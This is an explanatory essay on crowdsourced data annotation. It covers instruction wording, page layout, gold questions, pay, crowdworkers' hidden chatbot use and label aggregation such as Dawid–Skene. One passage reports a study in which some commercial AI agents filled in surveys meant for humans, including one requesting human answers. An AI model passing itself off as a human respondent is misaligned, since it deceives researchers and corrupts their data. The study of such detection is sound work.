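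Traditional annotation projects do something similar with trained staff, labelling a small batch, discussing the disagreements, revising the instructions and repeating. Park (2024) tested DynamicLabels, a tool that helps requesters use crowd workers' feedback to revise a list of labels. The 16 participants found that it helped them notice conflicts and unusual cases they might have missed.

Even without such a procedure, errors can show where the instructions fail. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares experts, students, crowd workers and a language model on marking which features of a product or service a text praises or criticises. Some annotators systematically misinterpreted the task, which the paper attributes to guidelines that were still ambiguous. This explanation is sensible, but the researchers didn't test it by giving a second group clearer guidelines.

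### A revision that left most answers unusable

Cheplygina, Perez-Rovira and colleagues (2021) provide the most discouraging evidence in *Crowdsourcing airway annotations in chest computed tomography images*. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to measure lung airways in slices of chest scans by drawing one ellipse around the inside of the airway and another around its outer wall. Workers who saw no airway were to put a small circle in the top right corner.

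In an earlier trial on one patient's scan, 67.8% of the answers were invalid, meaning that the researchers couldn't extract a measurement from them. The researchers rewrote the instructions to put more emphasis on the need for two ellipses. Of the 20,520 answers they then collected on 1,026 images from 24 patients, 57.2% were still invalid.

The difference between 67.8% and 57.2% is weak evidence of the new wording's effect, because the second study used many more scans and had no comparison group using the old instructions. The revision clearly didn't solve the problem. It may have helped a little, or the new images may have been easier.

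The 57.2% figure also overstates how often workers failed to follow the instructions. It includes 2,641 answers in which the worker indicated seeing no airway, which the instructions allowed. These answers were wrong, since an observer had selected images with a visible airway, but they didn't break the instructions. Without them, about 44% of all answers were invalid. The researchers found that images on which most workers reported no airway had low contrast or showed only part of the wall. Workers needed help recognising those airways, and another reminder about two ellipses wouldn't have helped them do that.

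Many other workers saw the airway but failed to draw two usable outlines. Workers earned ten cents for ten images. Most gave both valid and invalid answers, and none gave only invalid ones, which suggests that confusion or haste was a bigger problem than cheating.

Cheplygina and colleagues concluded that the drawing page should have checked the answers, for instance by requiring one ellipse to lie inside the other. They also regretted not asking workers about the task after the trial. Without workers' comments on what was confusing, the researchers had to guess which part of the instructions to rewrite.

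The valid answers were reasonably good. After the researchers took the median for each image, the workers' measurements of the inner airway correlated at 0.84 with an expert's, compared with 0.96 between two experts. For the outer wall, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.93. Many workers could therefore do the task once they understood what to draw, though not as well as a specialist.

### Can examples narrow what annotators produce?

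Examples in the instructions can also teach annotators something the requester didn't intend. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets of questions or other short texts that crowd workers had written for testing language models. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed the same simple word pattern, such as "How long did...", and so did about 61% of the texts the workers wrote.

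In one dataset, the requester wanted questions about which person or thing a phrase refers to. The requester followed one pattern, asking for a name, in 36% of the examples, and workers followed it even more often, in nearly 60% of their questions.

These figures alone don't show that the examples caused the repetition, because "How long" is a natural way to ask about duration. So Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions when the instructions had examples and in 38% when they didn't. For the naming pattern, the shares were 32% and 8%. The group was small, but the examples seem to have encouraged imitation.

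The repetition also affected the models. When the researchers trained models only on texts that followed the common pattern, the smaller models scored about 25% lower on texts that didn't follow it, and the larger models scored about 8% lower. A requester who wants people to write threatening messages for training a filter should therefore avoid giving five examples that all begin "I will", because the filter might learn those words better than the threat.

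Annotators have less room to imitate examples when choosing a label than when writing a sentence, but poorly chosen examples might still mislead them. In the dog study, accuracy on wolves and foxes was 37% (10 of 27 answers) with no examples and 15% (4 of 27) with random ones. The drop could easily be chance, but it is still a reason to try out examples on a few annotators before using them for a whole dataset.

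Parmar and colleagues recommend using many varied examples and showing each annotator a different random selection. This suits writing tasks, where the requester wants variety. For labelling, the example pictures can still vary, but every annotator should get the same rules and the same decisions on difficult cases, because differences in these could cause disagreement.

### Rewriting "draw a box around every pedestrian"

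The instruction "draw a box around every pedestrian" leaves unclear whether annotators should box a cyclist, a wheelchair user, a reflection in a shop window, someone pushing a bicycle or someone half hidden behind a van.

Suppose again that the labels will train a car to brake for people. The requester could first tell annotators this, then give a general rule: "Draw a separate box around every real person outside a vehicle, whether they are on the road or the pavement. Label people riding bicycles as cyclists and everyone else as pedestrians." The table covers the four awkward cases.

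| Case | Rule | Example | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | The label depends on whether the person is riding | A woman pushing her bicycle over a crossing is a pedestrian; box her without the bicycle | The same woman riding it is a cyclist |
| Wheelchair user | Label as a pedestrian and include the wheelchair in the box | A man in a wheelchair waiting at the kerb gets one box | An empty wheelchair outside a shop gets no box |
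| Reflection | Box people, but not images of them | A child standing beside a shop window gets a box | The child's reflection in the glass gets no box |
| Half-hidden person | Box the part you can see, and don't guess where the rest is | A head and shoulders above a parked car get a box | A coat hanging on a fence gets no box |

The last rule depends on the task. A developer whose system has to estimate people's full height might instead tell annotators to include the hidden part. The requester needs to make this choice so that 50 annotators don't each make their own.

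The instructions also need to give annotators a way to record doubt: "If you have zoomed in and still can't decide, draw a box, choose 'cannot tell' and give a reason: the picture is unclear, or the rules don't cover this." The requester should handle the two reasons differently. If the picture shows only a dark shape at the roadside, the requester can send it to a specialist or leave that part of the picture out of training, but labelling the shape as empty road would be dangerous. If several annotators report that the rules don't cover someone on an electric scooter, the requester should add a rule and relabel the scooter riders already in the data.

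Annotators will use "cannot tell" honestly only if they are still paid when they choose it. Some may overuse it to save time, so the requester should check a sample of those answers, particularly from anyone who chooses it far more often than others do on the same pictures.

Each example and counterexample should have a picture. For the half-hidden person, several pictures would be better than one, because an annotator who has only seen people behind parked cars may overlook someone behind a tree.

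To test the new instructions, the requester could give them to a random half of the annotators and the old sentence to the other half, and have both groups label the same few hundred street scenes. An expert who knows what the braking system needs should supply the reference boxes, because annotators who all left out wheelchair users would still agree with one another.

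## Which other features of a task reduce errors?

The layout of the labelling page affects annotators' answers, even when the instructions are identical. Kern, Eckman and colleagues measured this effect in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They recruited 917 people in the US through Prolific in late 2022, gave them all the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. In each layout, three annotators labelled each of 3,000 tweets.

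| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

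The highest share of tweets labelled as hate speech was a quarter larger than the lowest, although every layout used the same definitions. The single screen produced the fewest "offensive" and "hate speech" labels. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common layout, because it needs the fewest clicks. Survey researchers have long known that people settle for an answer that is good enough. Someone who has ticked "offensive" may feel finished with the tweet, whereas a separate screen makes them consider hate speech as well.

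The researchers then trained copies of BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each layout and tested every copy on the labels from all five. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it) ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language, and the models trained on single-screen labels did worst. For hate speech it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. These differences are modest, but the models also classified some tweets differently. For offensive language, agreement between their predictions, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 depending on the pair of layouts.

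The experiment had no reference labels, so it can't show which layout produces the fewest errors. In the earlier experiment on question order, which Kern and colleagues cite, the single screen produced more offensive-language labels (40.0%) than either two-screen version (35.4% and 33.8%), the opposite of the later result. A requester therefore can't correct for layout by adding a fixed percentage.

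Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, reanalysed the existing human ratings of the same tweets and also had seven language models label the tweets in 12 versions of the task. The share of positive labels had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across the human layouts and almost 6 across the models' versions, so replacing the annotators with models would not remove the effect of task design.

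### Wording and preference labels

Preference labels also depend on how the requester asks for them. For *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers ran experiments in which they changed only the question that asked people which of two behaviours they preferred. People's choices moved towards the rule the researchers had in mind, and the reward function learned from those choices generally improved. The size of the effect varied across the settings, which were artificial decision problems, not conversations with a chatbot. For chatbots, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the design of the rating page as "more of an art than a science", because few people have studied how small changes to it affect the answers.

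An extra step before the question can also shift judgments. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compares 60 annotators who did an exercise meant to bring lived experience into their judgments with 44 who did not. The average harm rating was 3.12 with the exercise and 2.78 without it. With the exercise, the median session was also longer, at 51 minutes rather than 44, and annotators' labels for the same item varied more. If the requester wants a range of views on harm, that variety may be worth the extra time. Without reference labels, though, we can't tell whether the higher ratings were more accurate.

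### ImageNet's yes-or-no question

ImageNet's annotators only checked whether pictures contained a named object, a narrower task than most users of the dataset would guess. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) explains that ImageNet's creators searched the web for the name of each category, then showed Mechanical Turk workers a grid of the results. The workers selected every picture that contained the object, regardless of what else was in it. If enough of them selected a picture, it kept its search term as its label. The workers didn't choose labels from a list or know what the other 999 categories were.

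This question makes people more likely to answer yes. Someone who sees a small terrier and the words "Scotch terrier" will probably accept the match, unaware that the list contains 23 other terriers. The dataset then records the breed for which the search engine returned the image.

To test how reliable the annotators' approval was, Tsipras and colleagues asked new workers the same kind of question about 10,000 of the photographs, with roughly 14 possible labels for each. For nearly 40% of the photographs, workers accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's own. Photographs that contain several objects can't explain all of this, because workers often accepted as many as ten labels for what they saw as a single object.

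The researchers next showed a new group all the leading candidate labels for a photograph at once and asked for one label per object. This group kept far fewer labels. Part of that drop was automatic, because each annotator could no longer accept every label. But the annotators also mostly agreed with each other, whereas random choices would have spread the votes across several labels.

Later relabelling projects fit this account. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels with a more careful procedure and found that ImageNet's original labels were no longer the best predictors of the new ones. Volkov and colleagues gave annotators related categories in groups, so that similar-looking ones were more likely to appear together. Neither project tested the yes-or-no question against the list with comparable annotators, and both changed much else,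 so the 2020 experiment that did make this comparison remains the more direct evidence.

A requester who shows workers a language model's label and asks "Is this right?" is more or less asking ImageNet's question again, and Schroeder and colleagues found that workers' labels drifted towards such suggestions. A short list that includes the labels most easily confused with the suggested one, plus "none of these", gives an annotator a reason to look for the difference between a sidewinder and a horned viper.

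### Splitting a hard judgement

Requesters often break a difficult question into easier ones. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), workers who rated conversations with a chatbot had to mark each turn before they could judge the whole conversation. This was meant to stop them from scoring conversations they hadn't read. The precaution is sensible, but the study had no comparison group that worked without this requirement, so we can't know how many errors it prevented.

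Splitting a question into parts can also increase errors. Suppose a requester replaces "Is this message a threat?" with three questions: whether it mentions harm, whether a real person is the target, and whether the writer is serious. If annotators answer each one correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will get all three right only 0.95³ = 86% of the time. Splitting therefore improves accuracy only if they answered the original question correctly less than 86% of the time. The requester can still use the separate answers to see whether annotators are struggling to identify the target or to judge the tone.

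Dividing the steps between people can also help. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues required some workers to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. These workers corrected fewer of the wrong figures. Rejecting a figure meant extra work for them, while approving it still took one click. The researchers recommend asking one group to judge the figures and another to correct the rejected ones. Requiring annotators to explain every "unsafe" label but no "safe" one similarly tempts them to choose "safe".

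### Blocking impossible answers

Software can reject an impossible answer, such as a box outside the picture, so the annotator can redo it immediately. Without this check, the requester would discover the problem after paying. The airway study had no such check on its pairs of ellipses, so nobody knows how many measurements one would have saved.

This kind of check tests only the form of an answer. A hurried worker could pass it by drawing two neat ellipses in the wrong place, and the requester would no longer see a malformed answer, the most obvious sign of trouble. The page should record failed attempts as well as the final answer. It should also reject only impossible answers and ask the worker to confirm unusual ones. A pedestrian box as tall as the whole picture is probably a mistake, but the pedestrian might be standing right in front of the camera.

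### Training, entry tests and feedback

Many projects train annotators and also screen them with an entry test and other filters, and then can't tell which step helped. The conversation project admitted only Prolific workers with a perfect approval rate and at least 1,000 earlier submissions. These workers also had to pass a quiz on the definitions, and the project later removed anyone whose answers to hidden test items matched the experts' less than 30% of the time.

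There is better evidence that training can change the labels people give. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, people who had learned a particular way of comparing behaviours followed it significantly more closely when they later gave preferences in the same setting. Training shifts labels in whatever direction the trainer chooses, so a mistaken lesson would spread to every annotator who took it. The researchers also warn that a badly designed training page can tire people out before they start labelling.

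Volkov and colleagues trained their seven annotators on categories chosen for their difficulty, then kept reviewing their work and giving each of them feedback. This is hard to do with hundreds of crowd workers who each stay for ten minutes. Automatic right-or-wrong messages are easier to provide, but they can make people miss a rare target more often, as the melanoma experiment showed.

An entry test also measures people on their best behaviour. Someone can concentrate for 20 practice items and then rush through the next 500.

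### How many gold questions does a test need?

Gold questions keep the test going during the work. Because annotators can't easily recognise them, they have to treat every item as a possible test. The requester sets a pass mark, and luck plays a large part if there are only a few questions. For an annotator who answers each question correctly with probability p, the chance of getting exactly k out of n right is

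(number of ways to choose k questions from n) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

If the pass mark is 8 out of 10, a careless worker who is right 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of passing. That is the sum of the chances of exactly 8, 9 and 10 correct answers, which are 12.1%, 4.0% and 0.6%. The table compares this with a test twice as long.

| Pass mark | Passes if right 60% of the time | Passes if right 90% of the time |
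|---|---|---|
| 8 out of 10 | 17% | 93% |
| 16 out of 20 | 5% | 96% |

If the two kinds of worker are equally common, 15% of those who pass the short test will be careless, compared with 5% of those who pass the long one. The long test requires ten more answers per worker, which add nothing new to the dataset. Twenty gold questions would take up 40% of the work for someone who labels 50 items, but 1% for someone who labels 2,000.

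### When the gold answer is wrong

A mistake in the gold answers hurts good workers most. Suppose a test has ten yes-or-no questions, the pass mark is eight, and one gold answer is wrong. A worker who is right 90% of the time will usually answer that question correctly and lose the point. They can then make at most one mistake on the other nine, or two if they answer the faulty question incorrectly and so match its gold answer. Their chance of passing falls from 93% to 79%. With two wrong gold answers, it falls to 50%.

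One wrong gold answer only slightly lowers the careless worker's chance of passing, from 17% to 14%, because they often miss the true answer and so match the false one. A longer test doesn't help if the same share of its gold answers is wrong. With two wrong gold answers among 20, the good worker passes 77% of the time.

Volkov and colleagues found a 12% error rate in ImageNet. At that rate, a requester who drew ten gold questions at random would have a 72% chance of including at least one with a wrong answer.

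If workers who get nearly everything else right keep missing the same gold question, its reference label may be wrong, and the requester should check it before rejecting anyone. The requester can also drop that question and rescore the earlier tests, but only if the platform keeps the individual answers.

### Gold questions as an incentive

Annotators who pass the gold questions can earn a bonus as well as continued access. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyse a contract that pays everyone a base amount and adds a bonus for those who pass. The company can't observe effort directly, so it estimates it from n gold questions.

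Liu and colleagues show that lengthening a test removes doubt about who deserves to pass more slowly when annotators adjust their effort to the test. If careful annotators become almost certain to pass, they can save effort by working only slightly above the pass mark, where luck matters again. To keep effort at the level it wants, the company has to set the contract so that the result stays uncertain. Under the paper's assumptions, the variance of the result can shrink only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. That quantity falls by about 60% when the test goes from 10 to 40 questions, whereas in an ordinary test the variance would fall exponentially.

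The analysis also suggests that gold questions need to have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. To find such questions among preference labels, the researchers used a reward model and picked the pairs of chatbot answers on which it was most confident. In most of the six datasets they checked, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. They advise having experts screen the candidates, which is important because even a few wrong gold answers do real damage.

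They tried the method on 90 Prolific annotators and compared it with the usual attention check, an item such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got every gold question right were more accurate on the other items than those who missed at least one, and this gap was wider than the one between annotators who passed the attention check and those who failed it. This makes sense because a worker can spot an instruction at a glance without reading the answers.

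The experiment is good evidence that realistic gold questions identify better annotators. It is much weaker evidence that the bonus works, because it compared two kinds of question, not workers with and without a bonus. The gold questions also included only clear cases, so an annotator might get all of them right and still be poor at the close calls for which the requester most needs a person.

### Pay and time

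In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) tested whether a bonus improves accuracy. They randomly divided 307 annotators into six groups that labelled images for a base payment of £4.50. Annotators in half of the groups could earn another £3 for accuracy. The bonus raised accuracy by 3%, while replacing a vague standard with clear rules raised it by 14%. Annotators given both the clear rules and the bonus were right about 87% of the time.

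The bonus was worth two-thirds of the base payment, so this is a poor return compared with writing better rules. Pay may still matter in ways the experiment didn't test. Every annotator had already accepted the base rate, so the experiment couldn't measure whether better pay attracts more skilled people or keeps them from leaving. It also didn't include a group on very low pay.

The group with clear rules and a bonus also took longer, averaging 3.4 seconds per image, 32% more than the fastest group, which had neither. At a fixed fee per image, an annotator who slows down that much to be careful earns about 24% less per hour, unless a bonus makes up the difference.

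Given the same figures, a requester who sets a time limit from a pilot with vague instructions and then adds detailed rules may cut off the people who follow them. A generous limit costs little when the payment is fixed, and the requester can still look for implausibly fast answers afterwards.

### When workers ask a chatbot

Workers paid by the task have an incentive to let a language model do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% used a model. A few weeks later, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific and estimated that about a third used one.

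The second team then tested ways to prevent workers from using a model. They randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task, which combined a request to write the summary without help with an obstacle to copying the text. The table gives the estimated share of workers who used a model.

| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
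| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use a model | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking workers not to use a chatbot, combined with an obstacle to using one, cut estimated chatbot use by over 40%. Asking people to summarise "in your own words" had no clear effect. Among the summaries that seemed to be human work, the direct request also reduced the share of essential keywords that workers kept by 6.2%. A ban may therefore make the summaries worse, but even a better summary from a chatbot is useless if the aim is to learn how people summarise.

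In 2025, *A Penny for Your Prompts* put copy-paste blocking to a harsher test with another 51 Mechanical Turk participants. At least 27.5% still seemed to use a language model, compared with more than 80% without the block, and 29.4% gave worthless replies, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an opinion. About one in seven left no keystroke data, perhaps because they had disabled the page's tracking script. The researchers recommend leaving copy and paste enabled and recording when participants use it, since this is the clearest sign of a chatbot. On Prolific, they tried a simple request and a promise not to use AI. Suspected use fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group, the drop could be due to chance.

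These results make some common precautions look weaker. Many researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues relied on speed to spot chatbot use, but in *A Penny for Your Prompts* workers suspected of using a model were if anything slower, taking a median of about ten minutes compared with six. A third of the surveyed researchers who had taken precautions had disabled copy and paste.

### How common is it now?

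Estimates from 2025 and 2026 of how often crowdworkers use AI models range widely, partly because researchers counted different things. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystrokes to check 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. About 9% gave answers they probably hadn't typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory saw signs of model use in up to 45% of submissions, but that is its worst case, not an average. Stanford GSB describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third said they had used a model for some of their survey work. That is consistent with 9% in any one study, since people who have used a model once don't necessarily use one every time.

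Software agents that complete a whole page without a person are a separate problem. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It reports agents in 11% to 16% of Mechanical Turk responses and at most 1% elsewhere, and says the agents it detected behaved more like old-fashioned bots than like language models. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform mattered several times more than agents did. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), on what appears to be the same study, adds that Prolific paid for it and built the detector. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had declined to take part, objected that outsiders can't check the detector.

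*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports more worrying results. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two studies used different tests, so neither result can replace the other, but both found that the choice of platform makes a very large difference.

A written request for human answers may work better on AI agents than on people. In February 2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts* tested whether three commercial agents would complete its survey. Google's Gemini agent refused every time. Anthropic's Claude agent refused all 30 times when the page asked for human answers, but completed the survey in 18 of 30 attempts when the page only blocked copying and pasting. Perplexity's agent got stuck on the page that blocked copying and pasting, and completed 7 of 30 surveys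 that asked for human answers. Newer agents, or agents given more cunning instructions, could behave differently.

### Chatbots and labels

All of these estimates come from surveys or writing tasks. The share of annotators who ask a chatbot whether a comment is "safe" may be lower, because clicking a label is less work than consulting a model. Annotators have more reason to use a chatbot when an item is long or difficult, such as a comparison of two page-long answers.

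Labels that annotators get from a chatbot could pass the usual checks. Three annotators who ask the same chatbot will tend to agree even when it is wrong. Gold questions may not detect these labels either, because a worker who consults a model should do well on clear cases, especially those that another model helped to select.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose comparing workers' labels with one another after accounting for a language model's answers. The requester first has a model label the same items. Suppose it marks 500 comments as safe. Two people who read those comments carefully should still object to some of the same ones, because both noticed problems the model missed. Two people who copied the model will object to none, and two who clicked at random will object to different ones. The method rewards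 agreement that the model's labels can't explain. It detected low-effort cheating in tests on real crowdsourced datasets, though its guarantees depend on assumptions about how workers cheat. It can't detect careful work on items where careful people and the model would all give the same answer.

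## How much can be corrected after the labels are collected?

Requesters usually pay for several labels per item, hoping the mistakes will cancel out. This works better when annotators make different mistakes than when they make the same ones.

### What more votes can fix

Suppose annotators choose between two labels, each annotator is right 70% of the time, and they err independently. A majority vote is then right 78.4% of the time with three annotators, 83.7% with five and 87.4% with seven.

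Now suppose the instructions leave a fifth of the items unclear, like the photograph of someone pushing a bicycle. Annotators are right 80% of the time on the clear items and 30% of the time on the unclear ones. Average accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70%, so a requester who checked only single labels would see no difference between the two jobs until they bought more votes per item.

| Votes per item | All errors independent | A fifth of the items unclear | The unclear items alone |
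|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.6% | 16.3% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 79.9% | 12.6% |
| 13 | 93.8% | 80.7% | 6.2% |

When a fifth of the items are unclear, accuracy never rises above 80.7%. Beyond 13 votes per item it falls towards 80%, because the majority is already right on nearly every clear item and extra votes make it wrong on more of the unclear ones. At five cents a label, going from three votes to seven on 10,000 photographs costs another $2,000. That raises accuracy by nine percentage points if errors are independent, but by less than four if a fifth of the items are unclear.

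Voting therefore corrects mistakes that annotators make independently, but not misreadings that most of them share. If a better rule raised annotators' accuracy to 80% on the unclear items too, three votes per item would give 89.6% accuracy, far more than any number of votes could achieve under the old rule.

Crowd workers can all agree on a wrong label. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a short text was consistent with the facts in a source text. Of the texts that all three workers called consistent, 37.9% were not. A single wrong word can make a text inconsistent, so people who skim will tend to miss the same errors.

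The researchers also tried a stricter rule, which recorded a text as inconsistent if any of the three workers marked it that way. This rule suits rare and dangerous cases but produces many more false alarms. If three independent annotators each catch 80% of unsafe messages and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, the strict rule catches 99% of the unsafe messages and flags 27% of the safe ones.

### Learning whom to trust

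A majority vote counts everyone equally. According to *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (2016), which analyses choices between two labels, this matches the best possible method only if all workers are equally accurate. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known alternative in 1979. Their method estimates how reliable each worker is without needing any reference labels:

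1. Guess the labels. If two of three workers marked a message unsafe, start by treating it as 67% likely to be unsafe.
2. Estimate each worker's error rates. Treat the guesses as correct for now, and count how often each worker said "unsafe" about messages that seem unsafe and about messages that seem safe. This gives every worker a confusion matrix. Estimate the overall share of unsafe messages in the same way.
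3. Re-weight the answers. Recalculate the probability for each message, giving more weight to workers whose answers separate unsafe messages from safe ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This can work because careful workers tend to agree with each other, while someone who clicks at random agrees with others only as often as chance would predict. If the first guesses are mostly right, they can be used to identify the weaker workers, and giving those workers less weight improves the next guesses. The final answer can depend on the starting point, though. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) notes that the procedure finds only a locally optimal solution, meaning one that small changes can't improve.

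### One worker against two

Suppose 20% of messages are unsafe. Worker A catches 80% of the unsafe messages and correctly clears 90% of the safe ones. Workers B and C always answer "safe", whatever the message says. For 1,000 messages, A's answers look like this:

| | Really unsafe | Really safe |
|---|---|---|
| **A says "unsafe"** | 160 | 80 |
| **A says "safe"** | 40 | 720 |

B and C outvote A every time, so the majority labels all 1,000 messages safe and misses all 200 unsafe ones. But B and C would have said "safe" anyway, so their answers contain no information. Once the method knows the error rates, it ignores them and relies on A. When A says "unsafe", the chance that the message really is unsafe is

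(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 67%.

The method would label those 240 messages unsafe. It would catch 160 of the 200 unsafe messages, and overall accuracy would rise from 80% to 88%.

The result depends heavily on how common unsafe messages are. If only 2% of messages were unsafe, the same answer from the same worker would mean a 14% chance that the message was unsafe, and the method would label it safe. A requester who worries more about missed threats than false alarms should keep the probabilities and send any message above a threshold such as 10% to a moderator.

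The method also couldn't learn these error rates from A, B and C alone. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) gives one set of conditions under which it can recover them: at least three annotators have labelled enough of the same items, and each one's answers vary with the true label. B's and C's answers don't vary in this way. If the method starts from the vote shares, it gives every message that A flags a one-in-three chance of being unsafe, and that estimate stays the same however many rounds it runs. It would need to learn A's error rates from gold questions or from items that more attentive workers also labelled.

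### How much does weighting help?

The gains are usually smaller than in the example, because few jobs have two people who label without reading. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), researchers trained classifiers on simulated crowd votes. Using Dawid–Skene labels instead of majority-vote labels raised one type of classifier's score by 1.2 to 1.8 points on F1, a 100-point measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. For a simpler type, the difference was less than one point. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which no method can do better than a plain majority vote.

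Researchers have adapted the method for particular problems. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes two of the best-known related methods, GLAD and MACE. GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is, while MACE looks for spammers by assuming that an annotator either gives the true label or produces noise. In *A Comparative Study on Annotation Quality of Crowdsourcing and LLM* (2024), GLAD did better than majority voting and Dawid–Skene.

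These methods can't be relied on to correct a misreading that most workers share. If eight of ten workers think a veiled threat doesn't count, the method's first guess will match their answer. It will then treat the two workers who understood the rule as too quick to answer "unsafe" and give their answers less weight.

Dawid–Skene also assumes that workers err independently given the true label, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls debatable. If several people make the same mistake for the same reason, the method treats their matching answers as independent evidence. This may help explain why its probabilities tend to be too extreme. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared stated probabilities with actual accuracy in 39 datasets labelled by people. Dawid–Skene was overconfident, with an average gap of 13.6 percentage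 points, while vote shares were underconfident, with a gap of 12.0 points.

A requester should therefore not take a figure such as 67% literally when the method has estimated the error rates itself. The requester can use a sample of reference labels to fit a single number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. In the tests by Singer and colleagues, this adjustment cut the average gap to 5.9 points for Dawid–Skene but only to 10.6 for vote shares.

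### The method needs to know who gave which answer

To estimate each annotator's error rates, the requester has to know which answers that annotator gave. A file that records only the totals for each message, such as "one unsafe, two safe", lacks that information. A file with columns called "annotator 1", "annotator 2" and "annotator 3" can be worse if different people fill the same column from row to row, because the method will treat each column as one person and calculate error rates for people who don't exist.

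The invented Harbour Comments dataset avoids this by giving each worker a random number, which hides their name but still links their answers. The number has to stay the same across batches. It identifies an account rather than a person, so if someone sells the account halfway through the job, the method will mix two people's habits.

Many released datasets contain only final labels, and few papers explain how those labels were chosen. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) wanted to study annotators' votes on two public collections of street images, EuroCity Persons and the Zenseact Open Dataset. The original votes for both were unavailable, so they had a professional platform collect more than 1.2 million new ones, which most people who download a dataset can't afford to do.

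Even with identifiers, estimating a worker's error rates requires enough labels from that worker. Someone who labels ten messages, two of them unsafe, can only have an estimated catch rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. More categories make this much harder, because the full method estimates two numbers per worker for a choice between "safe" and "unsafe", but 999,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 categories. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full method often overfits small datasets, and describes simpler versions, including one that gives each worker a single accuracy figure.

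That simplification would fail in the example with A, B and C. Because most messages are safe, B and C are right 80% of the time without reading them, while A is right 88% of the time. Using only these figures, the method would treat the two "safe" answers as good evidence and estimate the chance of harm as 10% instead of 67%.

### Buying labels only where they help

Requesters can also decide how many labels to buy as the results come in. If the first few annotators agree that a photograph shows a pedestrian, five more votes probably won't change the label.

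Liao and colleagues, two of whom work at the self-driving company Wayve, tested a way to cancel such votes before anyone does the work. In the EuroCity Persons job, 94 annotators answered six questions about each of 32,741 image crops, such as whether the object was a human being, a reflection or a statue. They averaged 0.9 seconds per answer, and each question received between five and twelve answers. The majority overruled 4.2% of answers. The researchers call these overruled answers minority reports.

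Their system predicts how likely a particular worker is to be outvoted on a particular question. It cancels a planned answer if that risk is high, but only after at least three people have answered and fewer than 20% of them disagreed with the majority. In a simulation on the recorded answers, it cancelled 35% of the repeat answers and left more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged. That would have saved about 92 hours of work. Cancelling the same share of answers at random changed more labels.

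The saving is impressive, but the 99.9% is how often the reduced vote matched the full vote, not how often it was right. If most annotators mistook cyclists for pedestrians, the system would keep that error and might cancel the answers of those who disagreed. It also counted "can't solve" as a minority report, so annotators who admitted doubt could lose work to colleagues who guessed. At the highest setting, 9 of 87 workers lost more than half of their later assignments.

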